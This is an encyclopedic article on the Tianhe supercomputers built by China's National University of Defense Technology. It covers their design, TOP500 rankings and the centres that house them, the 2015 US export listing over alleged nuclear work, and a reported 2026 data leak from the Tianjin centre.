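# The National University of Defense Technology and the Tianhe Supercomputers

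## NUDT, the Chinese military and the supercomputing centres

Tianhe (Chinese for "Milky Way") is a family of supercomputers that the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) designs in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province in south-central China. NUDT is a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Tianhe-1A ranked first on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in November 2010, and Tianhe-2 ranked first on six consecutive lists from June 2013 to November 2015.

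The best-known Tianhe machines are housed off NUDT's campus, at three National Supercomputing Centers in the northern port of Tianjin, in Guangzhou in the far south, and in Changsha, across the river from NUDT. Provincial and city governments paid much of the cost, and the customers include oil prospectors, geneticists and a maker of home appliances. NUDT is a military institution, but mostly civilian ones house the machines it builds. The US Commerce Department gave the military side more weight in 2015, when it put NUDT and all three centres on its Entity List, the list of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence.

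### Peak speed, sustained speed and the TOP500

A supercomputer consists of thousands of computers, or nodes, that work together on one problem over a fast internal network, the interconnect. In Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, the nodes pair general-purpose processors with accelerators, chips that do bulk arithmetic. Engineers measure speed in arithmetic operations per second. A petaflop/s is a million billion operations per second, and an exaflop/s is a thousand times more.

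Peak performance is the combined speed a computer's chips would reach if they never had to wait for data. Sustained performance is the speed the computer reaches on Linpack, a benchmark that times it solving a large system of linear equations. The TOP500 list, published every June and November, ranks computers by their Linpack results. Owners choose whether to submit results, so a fast computer can be missing from the list.

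The gap between peak and Linpack performance is large. For the Changsha centre's first Tianhe machine, TOP500's *Tianhe-1A Hunan Solution* lists a peak of 1,343 teraflop/s (thousandths of a petaflop/s) and a Linpack result of 772, or 57% of the peak. The test solved 2.2 million equations in as many unknowns. Solving *n* equations this way takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, so the run must have lasted about two and a half hours. Yang, Liao and colleagues (2011) reported in *The TianHe-1A Supercomputer* that the larger Tianhe-1A at Tianjin reached 2,566 teraflop/s out of a peak of 4,700.

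Linpack also runs efficiently because its arithmetic is so regular. *Development and Collaboration of NSCC-TJ*, a set of slides by Meng, the Tianjin centre's head of applications, reports that a carefully tuned simulation of flow around the globe ran at 809 teraflop/s on 3,750 nodes of Tianhe-1A, about a third of their peak.

### A university under the Central Military Commission

NUDT began as the PLA's Military Academy of Engineering, which Soviet advisers helped to set up. The academy opened in 1953 in Harbin, in China's far north-east. A few months before it opened, the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, took it under its direct leadership. NUDT answers to the commission today, whereas China's civilian universities answer to ministries or provinces.

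The rest of the institutional history comes from the university's own list of milestones. The academy moved south to Changsha in 1970, when China's leaders feared a war with the Soviet Union, and became the Changsha Institute of Technology. Several departments stayed behind or went to other institutions. The institute became the National University of Defense Technology in 1978.

In 2017, during a wider reorganisation of the PLA, NUDT absorbed the University of International Relations, the National Defense Information Institute, the Xi'an Communication Institute, the College of Electronic Engineering, the Sixty-Third Research Institute, and the meteorology and oceanography college of the PLA University of Science and Technology. The university now covers much more than it did when it built Tianhe-2, but its *At A Glance* profile still lists the Tianhe series first among its innovations, ahead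 of the BeiDou satellite positioning system.

### From Yinhe to Tianhe

NUDT's computer work began before the name Tianhe was used. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022) give the official account of its origins in *“天河”，刷新中国“速度”*, a feature on Tianhe and China's "speed" in the provincial newspaper Hunan Daily. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping gave the state commission for defence science and industry the job of building a Chinese supercomputer. Ci Yungui, the first head of NUDT's computer department, volunteered for it at the age of 60 and promised to get the machine built even if it cost him his life.

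His team drew the circuits by hand on thousands of sheets of paper, then wired the machine by hand, with 25,000 signal lines and 150,000 joints. Yinhe-1 ("Galaxy") was ready in 1983 and ran at 100 million operations a second.

Its successors are harder to date. Yinhe-2 was ten times as fast. Meng's slides date it to 1990, and Mao and colleagues date it to 1994. *Overview of Tianhe2 System and Application*, a talk by the NUDT professor Lu Yutong, gives 1992, which fits a project that ran from 1988 to 1992. Yinhe-3 followed in 1997 with 13 billion operations a second, and a machine that did a trillion came in 2000. Most accounts call the 2000 machine Yinhe-4, but Lu calls it Yinhe-3. Meng also lists a Yinhe-5 from 2007, which ran at 30 teraflop/s.

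NUDT unveiled the first Tianhe in 2009. Mao and colleagues describe the series as built on Yinhe technology, and the TOP500 still lists the Changsha machine under the model name "NUDT YH MPP", where YH stands for Yinhe.

Yang Xuejun's career shows how closely the designers are tied to the PLA. He enlisted in 1979, at 16, and took his master's degree and doctorate at NUDT. At 31 he became chief designer of Yinhe-3, and he later held the same role on Tianhe-1. Yang and five colleagues, all from NUDT's School of Computer, published the standard description of Tianhe-1A in May 2011, weeks before he became the university's president. In July 2017 he left to head the PLA Academy of Military Science, the armed forces' senior research institution, and two years later he was promoted to full general. This history does not show which programs run on the machines in Tianjin or Guangzhou.

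People also move from NUDT into the civilian centres. Lu was an NUDT professor when she gave her talk on Tianhe-2, and MDWiki's *National Supercomputer Center in Guangzhou*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists her as that centre's director. By June 2026 she was a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, a civilian university in Guangzhou, and ran the national centre in Shenzhen. She was also chief designer of LineShine, which had just taken first place on the TOP500 at 2.198 exaflop/s (Guangdong high-performance computing society, 2026, *重磅登顶全球 TOP500*).

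### Who designs, owns, operates and uses the machines

Much of the confusion about Tianhe comes from mixing up four roles. The designer develops the hardware and system software, the owner holds legal title to the machine, the operator runs it day to day and grants access, and the users run their computations on it. Ownership is the hardest of these to establish from public documents. It is much clearer who founded and funded each centre, so the table lists that instead.

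| | Tianjin centre | Guangzhou centre | Changsha centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer of its Tianhe machines | NUDT | NUDT | NUDT |
| Founders and funders | Central ministries; Tianjin Binhai New Area | Guangdong Province, Guangzhou City, NUDT and Sun Yat-sen University, with science ministry support | Hunan Province; Changsha City and a local science district joined for the 2022 machine |
| Operator | The centre itself, under a council that includes NUDT | Sun Yat-sen University, since September 2015 | The centre, on Hunan University's campus |
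| Typical users | Research groups, oil exploration, genomics, engineering firms | Universities, manufacturers, city services | Researchers, industry, provincial government |

The Ministry of Science and Technology approved the Tianjin centre, the first of its kind, in May 2009, according to Xinhua's *Supercomputing centers unveil new engine for innovation in China* (2019). Meng says that the science and finance ministries backed it from central government, and that Binhai New Area, a coastal development district, backed it locally. Civilian research money also helped pay for the design work. The science ministry put 940 million yuan into the phase of its high-technology programme that produced Tianhe-1A, and other sources added more than a billion.

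NUDT's role at Tianjin goes beyond design, since it has had members on the centre's governing council alongside local officials. Meng counts more than 410 research groups and companies as users. Of these, 38% work in basic science, 20% in biomedical research and 2% in oil exploration, which descriptions of the machine often mention. These are shares of users, not of computing time, and a single seismic job could fill all of Tianhe-1A.

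**Guangzhou.** Sources disagree most about who runs this one. MDWiki's article gives four bodies as the "operating agency": the provincial and city governments, Sun Yat-sen University and NUDT. Those are in fact the centre's founders. Qi (2012), in *Pilot System of Guangzhou Supercomputing Center Operates Officially*, reported that the four signed an agreement in November 2011 to develop Tianhe-2 and build a centre for it, and Sun Yat-sen University's *The National Supercomputing Center* names the same four as having set it up. (The speeds on that page are ten times too low, apparently through a slip in translation.)

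Who operated Tianhe-2 depends on the year. It was still in Changsha with its builders when it first topped the TOP500. NUDT, the Guangzhou government and Sun Yat-sen University announced the result there together, according to the university's *Tianhe-2 becomes the world’s fastest supercomputer and will enter SYSU East Campus* (2013). The university's *Tianhe-2 located in SYSU remains the world’s fastest supercomputer* (2013) dates the hardware's move south to between 28 September and the end of October 2013.

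On 6 September 2015, the city government formally entrusted management of the centre to Sun Yat-sen University. According to the university's *SYSU and Guangzhou government sign the NSCC-GZ entrusted management agreement* (2015), NUDT sent representatives to the ceremony but was not one of the two signatories. This account is the best evidence on the question because it comes from a party to the contract and describes a specific legal act. It also suggests that the city owned the centre, since a city can only hand over the management of something it controls. The two years between the move and the agreement are less clear.

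The users of the Guangzhou centre look much like those of any large computing service. China Daily reports that the centre has seven subcentres around Guangdong province, and that engineers at one customer, the appliance maker Midea, cut the time for some calculations from two or three weeks to a day or two.

Hunan province was the main investor in the Changsha centre from the start. It put up 720 million yuan, the science ministry approved the project, and NUDT was to supply the computer, according to Hunan University's *Foundation Laid for National Supercomputer Center in Changsha* (2010). The centre is on the campus of Hunan University, a civilian institution, and opened fully in 2014.

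The province, the city and a science district near the campus shared the cost of the 2022 replacement machine, and Hunan University took charge of construction, according to the Hunan Provincial Government's *Next-generation "Tianhe" Supercomputing System Starts Operation in Changsha* (2022). Hunan University is therefore the most likely operator, though the province credits it only with construction. NUDT again developed the computer, which had a planned peak of 200 petaflop/s.

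The province counts more than 2,000 users in 40 fields, and it is a user itself. During the Covid-19 epidemic, the centre ran a contact-tracing platform that followed the movements of Hunan's roughly 70 million people. Mao and colleagues report that it could place a person on a particular floor of a building and identify their close contacts within a minute. Civilian users can therefore include state bodies doing security-related work.

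### Tianjin and Guangzhou have a designer in common

Tianjin and Guangzhou have each had a record-breaking Tianhe, but neither city's supercomputing centre has authority over the other. The science ministry sponsors both, and nothing in their founding documents suggests that one is a branch of the other. The ministry approved the Tianjin centre on its own in 2009, and the Guangzhou centre came out of a separate agreement two years later, backed by a different province and city. In Xinhua's 2019 report on the Tianjin centre's tenth anniversary, a ministry official still described linking the national centres as the next step.

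These three centres have NUDT in common, but the link does not extend to the whole national system. Lu's overview of the six national centres shows that the other three use different designs: a Dawning machine in Shenzhen, and Shenwei machines in Jinan and Wuxi.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of sharing technology, facilities and people between the military and civilian sectors. Joske (2019), in *China Defence Universities Tracker*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, defines it as "maximising linkages between the military and the civilian sector" to build both economic and military strength. He adds that barriers between the two remain.

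People often explain Tianhe by the policy of civil-military fusion, so the policy's date matters. President Hu Jintao promoted fusion in 2007, by Joske's account, and its roots go back to the founding of the People's Republic. Xi Jinping announced in March 2015 that it would become a national strategy, and the Politburo ratified the decision a year later, according to NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University. Beijing Review's *Xi Calls for Closer Civil-Military Integration To Boost Army Combativeness* (2015) reports Xi's speech to the PLA's delegates that month, in which he called on the armed forces to carry out the strategy. Jamestown Foundation's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA’s Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies* gives 2014 instead, but March 2015 is better documented.

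By then Tianhe-1, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 were running and all three centres were open, so Xi's strategy cannot have produced them. They fit the looser policy of Hu's years well enough, since a military university designed the machines and civilian ministries and cities paid for them. The machines that came after the announcement are Tianhe-2A, an upgrade that entered the TOP500 in 2018; the Tianhe-3 prototype at Tianjin, from the same year; the 2022 machine at Changsha; and Tianhe Xingyi, which *National Supercomputing Center in Guangzhou* (Lockwood, 2026) places at the Guangzhou centre.

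Local officials adopted the language of military-civil fusion. *National SuperComputer Center Tianhe Simulation Cloud Platform 3.0 Launched* (2021), published by TEDA, the development zone that hosts the Tianjin centre, credits the centre with an industrial cluster "integrating military and civilian" but does not name the firms. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026) argues that Beijing has since dropped the phrase because it had become an irritant in relations with Washington, but kept the strategy.

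## The first Tianhe machines and the years at the top of the ranking

NUDT built the first three Tianhe machines around American chips. Tianhe-1 (2009) combined Intel processors with AMD graphics chips, Tianhe-1A (2010) used Nvidia graphics chips instead, and Tianhe-2 (2013) used Intel processors and accelerators. NUDT itself designed the interconnect from Tianhe-1A onwards, the processors that handle users' logins, the operating system and many of the programming tools.

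| | Tianhe-1 | Tianhe-1A | Tianhe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First TOP500 list | November 2009 | November 2010 | June 2013 |
| Site | Tianjin centre, after assembly in Changsha | Tianjin centre | Guangzhou centre, after first running in Changsha |
| Compute nodes | 2,560 | 7,168 | 16,000 |
| Chips in each node | Two 4-core Intel Xeons, one card with two AMD graphics chips | Two 6-core Xeons, one Nvidia graphics chip | Two 12-core Xeons, three 57-core Intel Xeon Phis |
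| Interconnect | InfiniBand, a commercial standard | NUDT's own | NUDT's own (TH Express-2) |
| Peak, petaflop/s | 1.21 | 4.70 | 54.90 |
| Linpack, petaflop/s | 0.56 | 2.57 | 33.86 |
| Linpack as a share of peak | 47% | 55% | 62% |
| Best TOP500 rank | 5 | 1 | 1 |

### How a processor and an accelerator share the work

A general-purpose processor such as the Xeon has a few complicated cores that can run any program. A graphics chip has hundreds of simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Linpack suits graphics chips because it spends most of its time multiplying large blocks of numbers.

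TOP500's *ORNL's Jaguar Claws its Way to Number One* (2009), a newsletter released with the list, describes how Tianhe-1 divided work between its Xeons and graphics chips. Each node ran two copies of the benchmark, and each copy used one four-core Xeon and one graphics chip. Three of the Xeon's cores did part of the multiplication, while the fourth kept the graphics chip supplied with data. The software adjusted the split as it ran so that neither chip was idle for long. It also sent the next block of data to the graphics chip while the chip was still working on the previous one.

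Most of Tianhe-1A's speed comes from its Nvidia graphics chips. Yang and colleagues put the peak of a node at 656 gigaflop/s (billions of operations a second), of which the graphics chip supplies 515. A program written only for the Xeons could never reach more than about a fifth of the machine's peak speed, and adapting it for the graphics chips meant rewriting part of it in a different programming language.

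### Tianhe-1

NUDT first tried to make its own accelerator. It started research on the Tianhe-1 series in 2005, tested its accelerator chip, the FT-64, in 2006 and evaluated a 1,024-node prototype in 2007, according to Yang and colleagues. *On Supercomputers, China's Tianhe-1A in particular* reports that Liu Guangming of the Tianjin centre later told visitors that the FT-64's peak performance "was not that good". NUDT therefore bought graphics cards from AMD.

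Tianhe-1's 2,560 graphics cards were consumer models, and NUDT had to slow them from 750 to 575 megahertz to keep them stable. The published peak of 1,206.2 teraflop/s already reflects the lower speed, with about 942 coming from the cards and the remaining 264 from the Xeons. It also includes 512 "operation" nodes that took no part in the benchmark. TOP500's *Tianhe-1* lists a benchmark result of 563.1 teraflop/s, or 46.7% of that peak. Excluding the operation nodes from the peak would bring the figure closer to 49%.

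Tianhe-1 entered the list in fifth place in November 2009, the highest rank a Chinese system had reached, but Jaguar, the American machine in first place, was three times as fast. Tianhe-1 fell to seventh the following June.

### Tianhe-1A

NUDT upgraded the machine in August 2010 to meet the Tianjin centre's needs. It replaced the AMD cards with Nvidia chips because, Liu said, the AMD cards had no error correction. Error correction matters in long computations, where one corrupted number in memory can spoil hours of work.

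The upgrade also replaced InfiniBand with a network of NUDT's design. It uses two chips: one connects each node to the network, and the other routes traffic between nodes. The nodes form a "fat tree", in which small groups share a local switch and the local switches connect to 11 large ones, with enough links higher up for distant nodes to exchange data quickly. The network chip can copy data straight from one program's memory to another's without involving the operating system, which shortens delays. Counting both directions, a link carries 160 gigabits a second. That is about twice the speed of common commercial networks, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2010*. (The same page gives each node two graphics chips, but its own totals of 14,336 Xeons and 7,168 graphics chips allow only one.)

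The Next Platform, a trade publication, believes, based on rumours, that the network was an enhanced version of InfiniBand rather than a new design. Yang and colleagues give the transistor count and manufacturing process of both chips, which is fairly good evidence that NUDT designed them. The rumour may have arisen because each lane of the network ran at 10 gigabits a second, the same speed as the fastest InfiniBand at the time. But NUDT put eight lanes in a link, where InfiniBand usually had four.

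Tianhe-1A also contained 2,048 of NUDT's own FT-1000 processors, eight-core chips compatible with SPARC, an American processor design. They were in the service nodes, where users log in, prepare programs and submit jobs, and did not contribute to the Linpack score. The operating system was NUDT's Kylin, a version of Linux. It gave each group of users a separate environment and kept their data apart, which was useful at a centre with hundreds of outside customers. It could also put idle nodes to sleep, which cut their power use by 90%.

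TOP500's *China Grabs Supercomputing Leadership Spot in Latest Ranking* (2010) reports that Tianhe-1A reached 2.57 petaflop/s, against 1.75 for Jaguar, and took first place in November 2010. No Chinese computer had led the list before. Tianhe-1A held first place for one list, until Japan's K computer overtook it in June 2011.

### The smaller copies in Changsha and Guangzhou

NUDT also built smaller versions of Tianhe-1A for the other two centres. Changsha's version had less than a third of the original's peak speed and first appeared on the TOP500 list in November 2011, in 16th place. The record-breaking original stayed in Tianjin, although Data Center Knowledge, a trade website, had reported in November 2010, when officials broke ground in Changsha, that the new centre would house it.

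The Guangzhou system was smaller still. TOP500's *Tianhe-1A Guangzhou Solution* lists 211.7 teraflop/s out of a peak of 335.7, and a best rank of 80th, in June 2012. The peak and core count both match 512 ordinary Tianhe-1A nodes, each with an Nvidia graphics chip, although the entry's title doesn't mention graphics chips. The same calculation gives 2,048 nodes for the Changsha system.

All three used the same kind of node, so comparing them shows roughly how efficiency falls as a machine grows. Linpack reached 63% of peak on 512 nodes, 57% on 2,048 and 55% on 7,168. Some loss is expected because a larger machine spends more of its time moving data between nodes, though differences in tuning could also have contributed.

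### Tianhe-2

Tianhe-2's accelerator, the Xeon Phi, is closer to an ordinary processor than a graphics chip is. *MilkyWay-2 supercomputer* (Liao, Xiao and colleagues, 2014), NUDT's own description of the machine, calls the design "neo-heterogeneous", meaning that each node has two kinds of chip with similar instruction sets. Programmers could therefore write for both in much the same way. NUDT added OpenMC, a tool that lets programmers mark the parts of a program that should run in parallel and treats processor and accelerator alike.

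Each node has two 12-core Xeons and three 57-core Xeon Phis, for a total of 195 cores. The 16,000 nodes therefore have 3,120,000 cores, which matches the total in TOP500's *Highlights* (2013). Each node has a peak of 3.43 teraflop/s, but the two Xeons supply only 0.42 of that, so a program that didn't use the Xeon Phis could reach at most about an eighth of the machine's peak performance.

TOP500 (2014) gives the exact measured speed as 33,862.7 teraflop/s, which is 61.7% of the 54,902.4 teraflop/s peak. The TOP500 website now labels this machine "Tianhe-2A", the name of a later upgrade with different accelerators. The Next Platform incorrectly lists four Xeon Phis per node, which would mean more than four million cores and a peak of about 71 petaflop/s. It also incorrectly gives Tianhe-1A's efficiency as 47%, which is the ratio for Tianhe-1. The speeds it quotes for Tianhe-1A give 55%.

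Tianhe-2's 62% of theoretical peak performance was ordinary for a machine with accelerators. Titan, the American computer in second place, paired AMD processors with Nvidia accelerators and reached 65%. The K computer, which had no accelerators, reached 93% but did less than half as much arithmetic per watt as Tianhe-2, which drew 17.8 megawatts during the benchmark.

NUDT's own processor in Tianhe-2 was the 16-core FT-1500, another SPARC-compatible chip. Each FT-1500 could do 144 gigaflop/s, compared with 211 for each Xeon. The machine had 4,096 FT-1500s, all in the front-end system. TOP500 counted only the Intel cores, and the FT-1500s would have added only about 1% to the machine's peak.

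The network, TH Express-2, was again a fat tree, with 13 top-level switches of 576 ports each. Intel's *Milky Way-2 Wins #1 Supercomputer in the World According to Top500.Org*, a press release from June 2013, gives its speed as 160 gigabits a second, the same as in Tianhe-1A. The nodes were five times as fast as Tianhe-1A's, so to keep them busy, a program had to do much more arithmetic on each piece of data it received.

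### Dongarra's visit to Changsha

The outside world learned the details from Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee who introduced Linpack and helps compile the TOP500. He attended a conference that NUDT held in Changsha on 28 and 29 May 2013, toured the development site and wrote a report. Tianhe-2 was running there two years earlier than expected.

In *Tianhe-2 supercomputer at 31 petaflops is title contender*, Owano (2013) summarised Dongarra's findings a week before the new list came out. Dongarra had received the benchmark results rather than running the test himself. The test used 14,336 nodes, about 90% of the machine, and reached 30.65 petaflop/s out of a possible 49.19 in a little over five hours. That running time is consistent with the other figures. The test used 50 gigabytes of memory on each node, enough for a system of about 9.5 million equations,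 which would take 5.1 hours to solve at the stated speed.

Dongarra thought most of the machine's features were Chinese. "They are only using Intel for the main compute part," he said in TOP500's announcement (2013), listing the interconnect, operating system, front-end processors and software as mainly Chinese. He was right about the engineering, but the Intel processors produced the entire Linpack score.

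Intel's help also explains some of the project's speed. The machine used a Xeon model that Intel had not yet released. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, delivered the first nodes in early April, and about eight weeks later NUDT had assembled the machine and run the full benchmark. The computer took first place on 17 June and moved that autumn to its new building on Sun Yat-sen University's East Campus in Guangzhou.

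### Why Guangzhou and not Tianjin

Guangzhou ordered the flagship that was placed there. In March 2012 the city's mayor, Chen Jianhua, told a conference that he would go to Changsha that weekend to order the fastest computer in the world, according to *Guangzhou to Spend 2.4 Billion RMB on the World's Fastest Computer* (Tan and Liu, 2012). The 2.4 billion RMB was then worth about $390 million. The Next Platform writes that the reasons for choosing Guangzhou "have never been explained but were probably political", which overlooks some local reporting and offers only conjecture about the motive.

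Shi (2012) reported in *'Tian He II' will be Located in the East Campus* that by May the city had signed a development contract with NUDT and chosen the site. The contract followed the November 2011 agreement between the centre's four founders. According to Intel's press release, the machine's main purpose was to speed up industry and the regional economy.

Guangzhou, a rich southern city, wanted a supercomputer for its industries and helped pay for one. It is not known whether Tianjin also wanted Tianhe-2, or whether anyone in Beijing preferred Guangzhou. Tianjin's machine was little more than a year old when the four partners signed their agreement, which may have weakened any claim Tianjin had to the next one, though this is a guess.

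### Six lists in first place

Tianhe-2 led all six lists with the same score. It was almost twice as fast as Titan at the start, and no other computer matched it in three years. In June 2013, NUDT's machines supplied 16.8% of the combined performance of all 500 systems. A smaller system related to Tianhe-2 followed in 2014 at a cloud computing centre in Lüliang, in northern China. TOP500's *LvLiang Cloud Computing Center* lists its performance as 2.07 petaflop/s, out of a theoretical peak of 3.07, and its best rank as 22nd.

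Tianhe-2's run in first place ended in June 2016, when Sunway TaihuLight, at the national centre in Wuxi, reached 93 petaflop/s. TaihuLight used less power than Tianhe-2 and its score was 2.7 times as high, though TOP500 (2016) called it twice as fast. First place stayed in China but passed to a different designer, the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering & Technology. All of TaihuLight's processors were designed and made in China.

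## Whether the Tianhe machines are military assets or civilian infrastructure

On 18 February 2015, while Tianhe-2 was still first on the TOP500, the US Commerce Department put NUDT and the Tianjin, Guangzhou and Changsha centres on its Entity List. Its stated reason was that Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The centres call themselves public computing services and can name many civilian customers. Both descriptions could be true, because thousands of users share these machines and no public record shows what most of those users run.

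### The US government's case

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the rule that put the listing into effect, makes the accusation in two sentences, one about NUDT's use of American chips and the other containing the nuclear claim. US export regulations define nuclear explosive activities broadly, to include researching, designing, testing or maintaining a nuclear device or its components. Calculating how an old warhead ages would qualify, so the accusation does not imply that anyone used Tianhe-2 to design a new bomb.

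A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the US Entity List. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an entity has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so, which is a much lower standard than proof in court. It can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

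The licence requirement covered every item subject to US export rules, however ordinary, even if the goods reached a listed body through another buyer. The department said it would review applications case by case, but it set a presumption of denial for the other seven names in the same rule, which it tied to the Haqqani Network, a militant group.

Xinhua's *Experts blast U.S. for blocking supercomputer tech exports to China* (2015) missed this difference. It called the list a "Denial List" and repeated a newspaper's statement that such licences are usually denied. That is true of the list in general, but it was not the policy set for these four. The milder terms may not have helped much. Christopher Brewster, a trade lawyer quoted in Welitzkin's *Blocking of chip exports could backfire* (2015), expected rigorous reviews and some refusals, and Commerce did refuse Intel a licence.

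The department published no evidence for the nuclear claim. The rule does not identify which centre did the work, when, or for whom, and it does not mention the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. In explaining how it handles requests for removal, the bureau writes that the committee uses classified information and that the details cannot be published. Additions to the list presumably work the same way.

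Horst Simon, then deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Welitzkin that he did not think Commerce would have acted without serious security concerns, though he expected the decision to cost Intel business and speed up China's own chip industry. He was expressing confidence in the process and gave no sign of having seen the evidence.

### What weapons designers do with a supercomputer

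The accusation is plausible because supercomputers are very useful to nuclear weapons designers. The United States has relied on simulation in place of nuclear tests since 1992, and China, which announced its last test in 1996, has the same need. To simulate a warhead, a designer divides a model of it into many small cells. The computer then calculates, in very short time steps, how pressure, heat and radiation pass from each cell to its neighbours. Smaller cells give a more accurate answer but need far more arithmetic.

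*The Tianhe-2 Supercomputer* (Tsay, 2013), a University of California study partly funded by the US Army, lists the main military and intelligence uses of supercomputers. Weapons designers use them to evaluate the explosives inside a nuclear weapon, assess the condition of the stockpile and predict how ageing will affect components. Intelligence agencies can use them to sift large volumes of images and text, or for cryptography.

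Tsay thought Tianhe-2 was likely to be used for national security work because of NUDT's role, and expected that work to include aircraft design, possibly of military aircraft. He also wrote that Tianhe-1A was "purportedly being used for military purposes and intelligence mining", but his source was a trade website's profile of the team that built it, which is weak evidence. He did not connect either machine with nuclear weapons.

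He did find that the science ministry was paying for supercomputer software in eight areas, including fission and fusion simulation, aircraft design, drug research and animation. Such lists cannot show whether the machines are military or civilian, because engineers simulate fission to design power stations as well as bombs, and fusion simulation is a large part of civilian energy research.

### The centres' case

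Early critics doubted that the machines had enough civilian work to do. Some called the first Tianhe a "giant gaming rig", and Tsay quotes a Beijing professor of automobile engineering who compared designing cars on Tianhe-2 to running after a chicken with an axe. If they had been right, civilian demand would have been a weaker explanation for building the machines, and a hidden military purpose would have looked more likely.

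The Tianjin centre set out to prove them wrong. Meng, its head of applications, spent more than 20 days adapting a widely used drug-research program that would not run on Tianhe-1, according to China Daily's *Dedicated scientists help build supercomputer*. His team later developed software that turns geological survey data into detailed images for oil and gas companies, which had been renting computer time in the United States and Europe.

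According to TEDA, about 6,000 clients were using the centre by 2021. One of them, Tianjin Motor Dies, makes the tools that press sheet metal into car parts. It connects remotely to Tianhe-1 to predict surface defects in door panels, and this research is now 30 times faster. The company supplies General Motors, Ford and Tesla, so American carmakers have benefited indirectly from a centre on the Entity List.

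Another client, Motimo, used the centre to develop membranes for water treatment. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the centre and several hospitals built a system that read a lung scan within ten seconds, with 83% accuracy. More than 100 hospitals and institutes adopted it. TEDA is promoting its own business district, so its performance figures warrant some caution, but the customers are real companies with an obvious use for simulation.

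The case for Guangzhou is similar. Li (2019) reported in *Supercomputing star* that a research institute of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had used the Guangzhou centre to simulate the South China Sea and large biological molecules. Researchers in Hong Kong can also use the machine through a link provided by the institute. Besides its work for Midea, the centre runs traffic-management software.

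This evidence shows that the civilian services are real, but some American descriptions omit them. The Record's *US adds seven Chinese supercomputing entities to economic blacklist* quotes an analyst who calls the bodies listed in 2015 "PLA supercomputing institutions". That is accurate for NUDT but not for the three centres, which civilian governments and universities founded or run.

However, civilian customers do not rule out military ones. TEDA lists government agencies among the clients. It also names an innovation centre of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA academy that Yang Xuejun left NUDT to lead, as a tenant of the industrial park where the Tianjin centre is based. Sharing a park does not prove that the academy uses Tianhe. But the centres publicise their numbers of clients, tasks and projects, and a client count would look much the same if a few military users took a large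 share of the computing time.

### Beijing's response

Any official response from Beijing to the 2015 listing is hard to find. The news spread only in April, seven weeks after the rule took effect. The transcript of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on April 9, 2015* (2015) covers disputes with the Philippines, Japan and India but not supercomputers. This was only one briefing, and the ministry may have commented elsewhere. The next day, an employee of the Guangzhou centre declined to comment, adding "We are not very clear on this situation", according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*.

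Xinhua described the listing as an attempt to stifle a competitor and noted that the US Energy Department had just announced another $200 million for its own supercomputer. It quoted Jack Dongarra, who said the US government was trying to stop the spread of high-performance computers in China, and an Intel spokesman, who said the chips were ordinary products available worldwide. Xinhua reported the nuclear allegation without denying it. When Washington listed more supercomputing bodies in 2021, the Foreign Ministry also complained that the US was suppressing Chinese technology companies, Janes reported.

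Another defence of China is that other nuclear powers also use supercomputers to simulate nuclear weapons. In the United States, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used Sequoia, which led the TOP500 a year before Tianhe-2, mainly for this purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states and does not forbid it to simulate its own warheads.

This is a fair answer to anyone who finds the alleged work sinister in itself, but anyone who gives it can no longer claim that the machines are purely civilian. Cannini (2015) makes the same concession in *US bans Intel Xeon exports to China's Supercomputer centers*, a post to a mailing list for people who build computer clusters. He expected the ban to backfire, yet asked how surprising it could be that China's nuclear weapons programme used such computers, when one of the listed bodies was a university of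 defence technology. He had no inside knowledge, so his post does not confirm that the programme used them.

The comparison with the United States is also inexact. Sequoia belonged to a weapons laboratory, whereas the Tianjin centre sells computing time to makers of car parts and water filters. For the Entity List, the committee considers only whether an activity is contrary to US interests, so it can consistently object to Chinese weapons work that resembles America's own.

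### The alleged theft from the Tianjin centre

In February 2026 an anonymous seller posted files that may be the first direct evidence of weapons work at the Tianjin centre. The seller offered more than 10 petabytes of the centre's data (10 petabytes would fill about 10,000 good laptops). Two days later, a Telegram channel called FlamingChina began releasing samples.

In April, Yee reported for CNN in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that the centre served more than 6,000 clients, some of them defence agencies. The seller claimed that the data was linked to NUDT, to the state company that makes China's military aircraft and to the one that makes its airliners.

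In *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, the cybersecurity blog NetAskari examined a few gigabytes of the leaked files and judged them genuine. They included a long report from 2025 on tests of a bunker-buster, a weapon that penetrates underground shelters. The report came with computer models of targets: several bunkers, an aircraft carrier and HIMARS, an American rocket launcher that Taiwan has bought. The blogger, who is not a weapons expert, left the military assessment to others.

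The sample set also included a document marked secret for ten years, which the blog identifies as the bunker-buster report. The Chinese term on it, *mimi*, is the lowest of China's three classification grades, so the marking doesn't support Yee's reference to "highly classified" documents.

SpyCloud, a security company, reached a similar view of the samples in its *February Cybercrime Update* (2026). Most of them concerned defence research, and screenshots pointed to the Tianjin centre. One folder dealt with the shape and radar visibility of flying-wing aircraft, and mentioned the X-47B, an American stealth drone. That folder may be less sensitive than it looks, because Chinese engineers openly published research in 2025 that used the X-47B as a test case. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told Yee that the samples were "exactly what I would expect to see"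 from such a centre.

The samples are probably genuine, and they make it likely that conventional weapons work was done at Tianjin. The link to NUDT is less well supported. The seller claims it, but neither NetAskari nor SpyCloud describes a file from the university.

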